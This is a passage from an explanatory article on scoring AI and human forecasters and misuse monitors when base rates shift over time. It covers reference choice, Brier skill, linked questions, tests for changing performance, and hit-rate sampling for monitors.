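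| Base rate | Alarms, fixed threshold | Alarms, adaptive threshold | Events caught, fixed threshold | Events caught, adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 90% | 77% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 5.0% | 90% | 49% |

When events become ten times as common, the adaptive threshold rises until the monitor misses half of them. The operator still sees the usual number of alarms, and precision rises from 18% to 98%, so the monitor seems to have improved.

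A steady number of alarms is still useful to a team that can check only so many a day. To avoid missing a real increase, the team can also record the threshold on the original score scale, which rises from about 1.7 to 3.0 in the example. Recording only α*ₜ* might not be enough, because the operator may also be updating the set of past errors that determines the width.

The team can also keep the original threshold running in the background without responding to its alarms. In the example, the share of cases it flags would rise from 5% to 12.7%. Harmless drift could cause the same rise, so people would need to check a random sample of the cases that only the original threshold flags.

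## A scoring procedure that allows for a moving base rate

An evaluator can combine the methods from earlier sections into one procedure:

1. Decide which questions count and sort them into fixed types.
2. Record what forecasters could have known on each forecast date.
3. Build several reference forecasts, using earlier data only.
4. Choose a main reference by how well each one predicted earlier periods.
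5. Score each period and question type separately.
6. Check that a forecaster with no skill scores zero.
7. Report the results under every reasonable reference, with margins of error.

Suppose a tournament asks 200 yes-or-no questions every quarter. Over eight quarters, the share that resolves Yes is 40, 38, 34, 32, 28, 26, 22 and 20%. In the last quarter, an AI has a Brier score of 0.158. Its skill is 8.7% relative to the average rate of the seven earlier quarters, but only 1.3% relative to a trend line through the same quarters.

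### Questions and records

The organisers first need to write down who chooses the questions, which topics they cover, how far ahead they look and what counts as a Yes. Without these rules, nobody can tell whether the base rate fell from 40% to 20% because the world changed or because the choice of questions did. Thomas and colleagues describe an early handwriting-recognition contest where Census workers had written the training examples and high-school students wrote the test. Systems with less than 1% error on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. If the organisers have to change their rules, they can use both sets for one quarter and measure the difference.

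The records should include the date of each forecast and the outcomes that were public by that date. Economists have a similar problem because agencies keep revising figures such as GDP. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) therefore advises testing forecasting models on the figures available at the time of each forecast.

A quarter's measured base rate can also change after the quarter ends. Suppose that 30 of the seventh quarter's questions are still open when the eighth begins, and that all 30 later resolve No. The rate among the settled questions is 44 out of 170, or 26%, but it falls to 22% once all 200 have resolved. An evaluator can avoid this error by using only quarters in which every question has passed its deadline, but the data will then be slightly older.

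*Hindcast* (2026), which tests language models on past prediction markets, gives each question its own information date, the day before the market closes. This rule is clear and easy to check, but it limits the test to forecasts made a day ahead.

### Choosing a reference

When the last quarter begins, the evaluator knows the rates for the first seven quarters and can predict the eighth in several ways. The table shows four methods and their typical (root mean square) errors when predicting quarters four to seven from the quarters before them.

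| Reference | Typical past error, in percentage points | Forecast for the last quarter | Brier score in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier quarters | 8.4 | 31.4% | 0.1731 |
| Average of the last two quarters | 4.5 | 24.0% | 0.1616 |
| Latest quarter | 3.2 | 22.0% | 0.1604 |
| Linear trend | 0.8 | 19.4% | 0.1600 |

The full average was too high every time, by 5 to 11 points. The trend line had the smallest past error, so it becomes the main reference. The evaluator should make this choice before seeing any answers from the last quarter. Otherwise, they could pick whichever reference makes the AI look best.

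Four quarters are a short test. When Thomas and colleagues compared ways of predicting benchmark scores, they required at least five years or 12 months of unbroken history. The rates in the example are also smoother than real ones would be. With 200 independent questions, chance alone moves a quarter's rate by about three percentage points, so a line would rarely fit the rates to within one point.

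The line is still a sensible choice when the data have realistic noise. If the true rate falls by three points a quarter, a line through seven quarters has a typical error of 2.7 points, compared with 12 points for the full average. If there is no trend, the line's typical error is still 2.7 points and the average's is 1.2. Using the line when there is no trend worsens the Brier score by about 0.0006, while using the full average when there is a trend worsens it by about 0.014.

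But the straight line is unsuitable for long-range forecasts, because it predicts a negative rate by the fifteenth quarter. Fitting the trend to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a Yes, avoids impossible rates and gives 20.4% for the last quarter, close to the straight line's forecast.

### Scoring by quarter and question type

If the evaluator pooled all eight quarters and used the overall rate of 30% as the reference, a forecaster who knew only each quarter's rate would have a skill of 2.2%. That is more than the 1.3% the AI has against the trend line. Scoring each quarter separately removes this false skill.

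Question types can have the same effect within a quarter. Suppose half of the last quarter's questions are of a type that resolves Yes 15% of the time, and the other half are of a type that does so 25% of the time. A forecaster who knew only these two rates would score 0.1575, slightly better than the AI. If the evaluator built the reference by estimating each rate from 200 earlier questions, chance errors would raise its score to about 0.158, level with the AI. Splitting the questions into smaller and smaller types eventually makes the reference worse, because the estimates become too noisy.

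To check the whole calculation, the evaluator can score the main reference as if it were a competitor. It should have zero skill in every quarter and for every type.

### Is the lead larger than chance?

The AI's lead over the trend line is only 0.002. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive a formula for how much luck affects such a lead. If the reference gives a probability *r*, the AI gives *f* and the true probability is *q*, the difference between their squared errors has a variance of

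4*q*(1−*q*)(*r*−*f*)².

A forecaster who copies the reference always has a lead of zero. Departing further from the reference may produce a larger lead, but the result also depends more on luck.

The formula requires the individual forecasts, but we can estimate their spread from the AI's score. If its probabilities are accurate, their variance equals its improvement in score over always forecasting 20%, which is 0.160 − 0.158 = 0.002. Its forecasts would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points around 20%. With 200 independent questions, the leads and standard errors are as follows.

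| Reference | AI's skill | AI's lead in Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier quarters | 8.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0069 |
| Average of the last two quarters | 2.2% | 0.0036 | 0.0034 |
| Linear trend | 1.3% | 0.0020 | 0.0026 |

Only the lead over the full average is more than two standard errors from zero, and that average was plainly out of date. The other two leads could easily be due to chance. Against the trend line, the 95% interval for the AI's skill runs from about −2% to +4%. If the AI's forecasts were typically 15 points away from the reference instead, the standard error would be about 0.0085, and even the lead over the full average would be doubtful.

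Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.02, and about 1,400 for a lead of 0.01. They assume independent questions, evenly balanced outcomes and forecasts that are typically 15 points from the market price. The AI in our example stays closer to its reference, which reduces the noise, but its lead is so much smaller that detecting it would take about 1,950 questions, or almost ten quarters.

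A different test gives slightly stronger evidence of skill. If the evaluator randomly shuffled the AI's answers across the last quarter's questions, its average score would worsen from 0.158 to about 0.162, and only about 6% of shuffles would score as well as the real answers. The AI may therefore have some ability to tell questions apart, even though it hasn't clearly beaten the trend line. The two tests can disagree because varying answers at random scores worse than a constant forecast, so a forecaster whose answers vary needs some information just to match the constant.

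To compare two AI systems, the evaluator should take the difference between their scores on each question. Li and colleagues did this for two versions of Claude Opus on about 1,500 prediction-market questions. The older version scored 0.183 and the newer one 0.192. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, but the paired difference was statistically significant. Pairing helps because models tend to make large errors on the same questions. In this study, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62. At that correlation, if the two models' errors are equally variable, pairing gives the same precision as using 2.6 times as many questions without pairing.

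With many entrants, some will also stand out by chance. Even if all 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested had been exactly as good as the market, about 13 would have appeared significantly worse.

### Questions with a common cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose that the answers to 50 policy questions depend only on which of two evenly matched candidates wins an election. A careful forecaster gives each a 50% chance and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that one candidate will win and answers 90% or 10% accordingly, scoring 0.01 if that candidate wins and 0.81 otherwise. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler has an even chance of finishing far ahead in any one test. Paleka and colleagues warn that benchmarks can reward this strategy.

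Most links between questions are weaker. If questions come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the score differences of two questions in the same group, the variance of the average difference is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (*m*−1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. If the last quarter's 200 questions cover 40 events, with five questions per event, and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the questions give as much information as about 111 independent ones. The standard errors grow by a third, so the AI's lead over the full average falls from 2.2 to 1.6 standard errors.

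A single large group of linked questions reduces the effective number of questions more. If 100 questions depend on one election, with a ρ of only 0.1, and the other 100 are independent, the 200 together are worth about 34 independent questions. The evaluator can recover much of the loss by giving the election questions less weight. If the AI's true lead is the same on both kinds of question, the best weights raise the effective number to about 109. Some forecasting tournaments already weight questions to counteract linked outcomes.

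*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the design effect on AI benchmarks. One test used school maths problems made from templates, where changing the numbers gives a new variant. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between programming tasks from the same software project was much lower, at about 0.03.

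The usual remedy is to estimate the extra uncertainty from how much the groups in the test differ, but this fails when there are few groups. Qiu found that, with tasks from only two software projects, intervals estimated this way contained the true score 53% of the time, compared with about 95% for intervals based on a correlation from earlier results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that standard intervals fail on grouped questions. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian one that modelled the groups was reliable at every sample size.

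A tournament could estimate ρ from earlier quarters in the same way, but it would first have to keep the mix of question types constant. Qiu shows that a changing mix of subjects can look exactly like linked questions. In one maths benchmark, the apparent link disappeared once each sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

Forecast errors can also be correlated over time, since an error this week often persists into the next. Weather researchers routinely correct for this. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) tests 61 forecasts that start six days apart. At a range of 35 days, the errors of neighbouring forecasts had a correlation of 0.08. Under the common correction *N*(1−*r*)/(1+*r*), where *N* is the number of forecasts and *r* is this correlation, the 61 forecasts count as about 52 independent ones.

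### When performance changes over time

Economists usually compare two forecasters with a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). It divides the average difference between their scores by a standard error that allows for links through time:

DM = *d̄* / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/*n*].

Here *d̄* is the average difference over *n* forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences *k* steps apart. A value beyond about ±2 is unlikely if the forecasters are equally good. The test works with many kinds of score, but it assumes that the differences vary around a constant average.

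The size of each win matters as well as the number of wins. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The average difference was close to zero, though Metaculus warns against reading that as a tie. A test that only counted wins would have clearly favoured the professionals.

An average can also hide a reversal. Suppose a different AI does worse than the reference by 0.02 in quarters three to five and better by 0.02 in quarters six to eight. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test would not detect a difference. Yet with 600 independent questions in each period, and forecasts typically 15 points from the reference, both differences are more than three standard errors from zero.

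Rossi reports that the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. A standard test for bias over the whole record gave a p-value of 0.81, because the errors cancelled out. Testing one stretch of years at a time revealed the bias.

Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, propose two tests for changes in relative performance. The fluctuation test, which suits gradual changes, compares the forecasters in a window that moves through the record, such as two quarters at a time, and takes the largest difference. Its threshold for significance is higher than an ordinary test's because each window is another chance for a false positive. For a sudden switch, the one-time reversal test tries each possible date and estimates when the switch happened.

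These tests are still needed after finding that the base rate has changed. Rossi shows that a change in the process behind the outcomes doesn't always change how well a model forecasts, and that performance can change for other reasons. For example, two AI systems that both follow the fall from 40% to 20% may keep the same ranking.

It is hard to establish any change from a short record. The bots' measured scores against the professionals ranged from −8.9 to −20.0 across the first four Metaculus tournaments, but Metaculus notes that their true score might have been −15 in each. According to Wilson, the small change between spring and summer 2026 could also easily have been due to chance (p = 0.78).

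Checking a leaderboard continually also creates a problem. If an organiser runs an ordinary 5% test after each of eight quarters and announces the first significant result, the chance of a false announcement rises to over 15%. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every point in time. This lets an organiser check the results after every question and stop at any time.

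The method doesn't require a stable process, and the outcomes may react to the forecasts, but its intervals are wider than ordinary ones. With one common construction, they are at least 1.5 times as wide, so the AI's lead over the full average would no longer be significant even with 200 independent questions. Choe and Ramdas compared the news site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The betting odds scored better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games.

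Linked questions can distort the results of this method too, because its true difference takes account of everything known before each outcome. Once the first of 50 questions about an election is answered, the other 49 are no longer uncertain, so a lucky guess about the winner would count as a real lead. An organiser should treat all the questions about the election as one observation. The running average can also hide a recent reversal, so the organiser should still plot each quarter's result.

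### The version for monitors

For a monitor, the evaluator should report the hit rate and false alarm rate for each period, along with precision at one or more stated base rates. The table shows a hypothetical monitor over three quarters.

| Quarter | Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Observed precision | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% | 48% |
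| Fourth | 0.2% | 90% | 1% | 15% | 48% |
| Eighth | 2% | 45% | 1% | 48% | 31% |

The monitor worked as well as ever in the fourth quarter, when events were rare, and missed more than half of the events in the eighth. Someone who saw only the observed precision would think that it had failed in the fourth quarter and recovered by the eighth.

To measure the hit rate, reviewers also need to label a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose the monitor checks 100,000 cases in the first quarter and raises 1,890 alarms, of which 900 are true. If reviewers label 2,000 of the 98,110 unflagged cases and find two events, the best estimate is about 98 missed events and a hit rate of 90%. But each event in the sample represents about 49 missed events, so the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 72% to 99%.

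Reviewers can narrow the interval by pooling samples from several quarters, but this can hide a recent decline. Events can also share a cause. If one attacker's script produced 500 of the 900 attacks that the monitor caught, those 500 provide little more evidence than a single attack, so the evaluator should also report the hit rate for each kind of attack.

### How far the comparison with climate goes

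The arithmetic of base rates and averages is the same for rainfall and court rulings, but climate scientists have three advantages. Their records cover many decades, a degree of temperature means the same as it did in 1950, and they know why the world is warming.

The tournament has only seven earlier base rates, and no one knows why the rate has fallen by three points a quarter. People also choose the questions; Metaculus, for example, writes some specially for its bot tournament and takes others from its main site. If organisers notice that only a fifth of their questions resolve Yes, they may look for more balanced ones, and the trend could reverse within a quarter. The 15-year average and the 1975 hinge work well for US temperatures, but they don't help in choosing how many quarters of questions to use here.

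Misuse is even harder to predict because attackers adapt to defences. Rossi discusses a similar problem in economics, which Robert Lucas described in 1976. People change their decisions when a policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can mispredict the new policy's effects. If a monitor blocks one kind of attack, attackers may switch to another that it rarely catches. The measured attack rate then falls while the real rate stays the same, and an operator who extrapolated the trend would expect fewer attacks than the evidence supports.

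Forecasts can also weaken the patterns they rely on. Rossi mentions this as one possible reason why oil prices, which helped to predict share prices in the 1970s, later stopped doing so. If AI forecasters start trading on prediction markets, the market price will become harder to beat, and a system of constant skill will seem to get worse when scored against it.

Evaluators have some advantages over climatologists. They can ask 400 questions next quarter instead of 200, whereas climatologists get only one winter a year. Evaluators can also keep the rules for choosing questions fixed, and market prices often show what informed people expected at the time.

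Researchers have used several parts of the procedure on AI systems. Others come from statistics, economics or weather forecasting, and only reasoning by analogy supports applying them to AI.

| Step | Already used on AI systems | Carried over by argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question types | Separate scores for market and dataset questions | Running old and new question rules side by side |
| Dated information | Backtests with an information date for each question | Dated records of base rates, like those for GDP |
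| References from earlier data | Market prices and historical rates | Trend lines for base rates |
| Choice by past error | Predictions of benchmark scores | The same choice for base rates |
| Separate scoring | Base rates for each period, though taken from the test period itself | Rates for each period and type from past data only |
| Check for zero skill | Market-price copiers, which score zero by design | Entering a base-rate forecaster in the whole procedure |
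| Linked questions | Design effects in maths and programming tests | The same correction for forecasting questions |
| Changing performance | Ordinary paired comparisons | Fluctuation tests and confidence sequences |
| Monitors | Precision at an assumed attack rate | Regular random samples of unflagged cases |

Organisers who have kept their old questions and forecasts could test the choice of reference without collecting new data. They could apply the procedure as of the start of each past quarter and check whether the resulting reference predicted that quarter's rate better than a simple average did.
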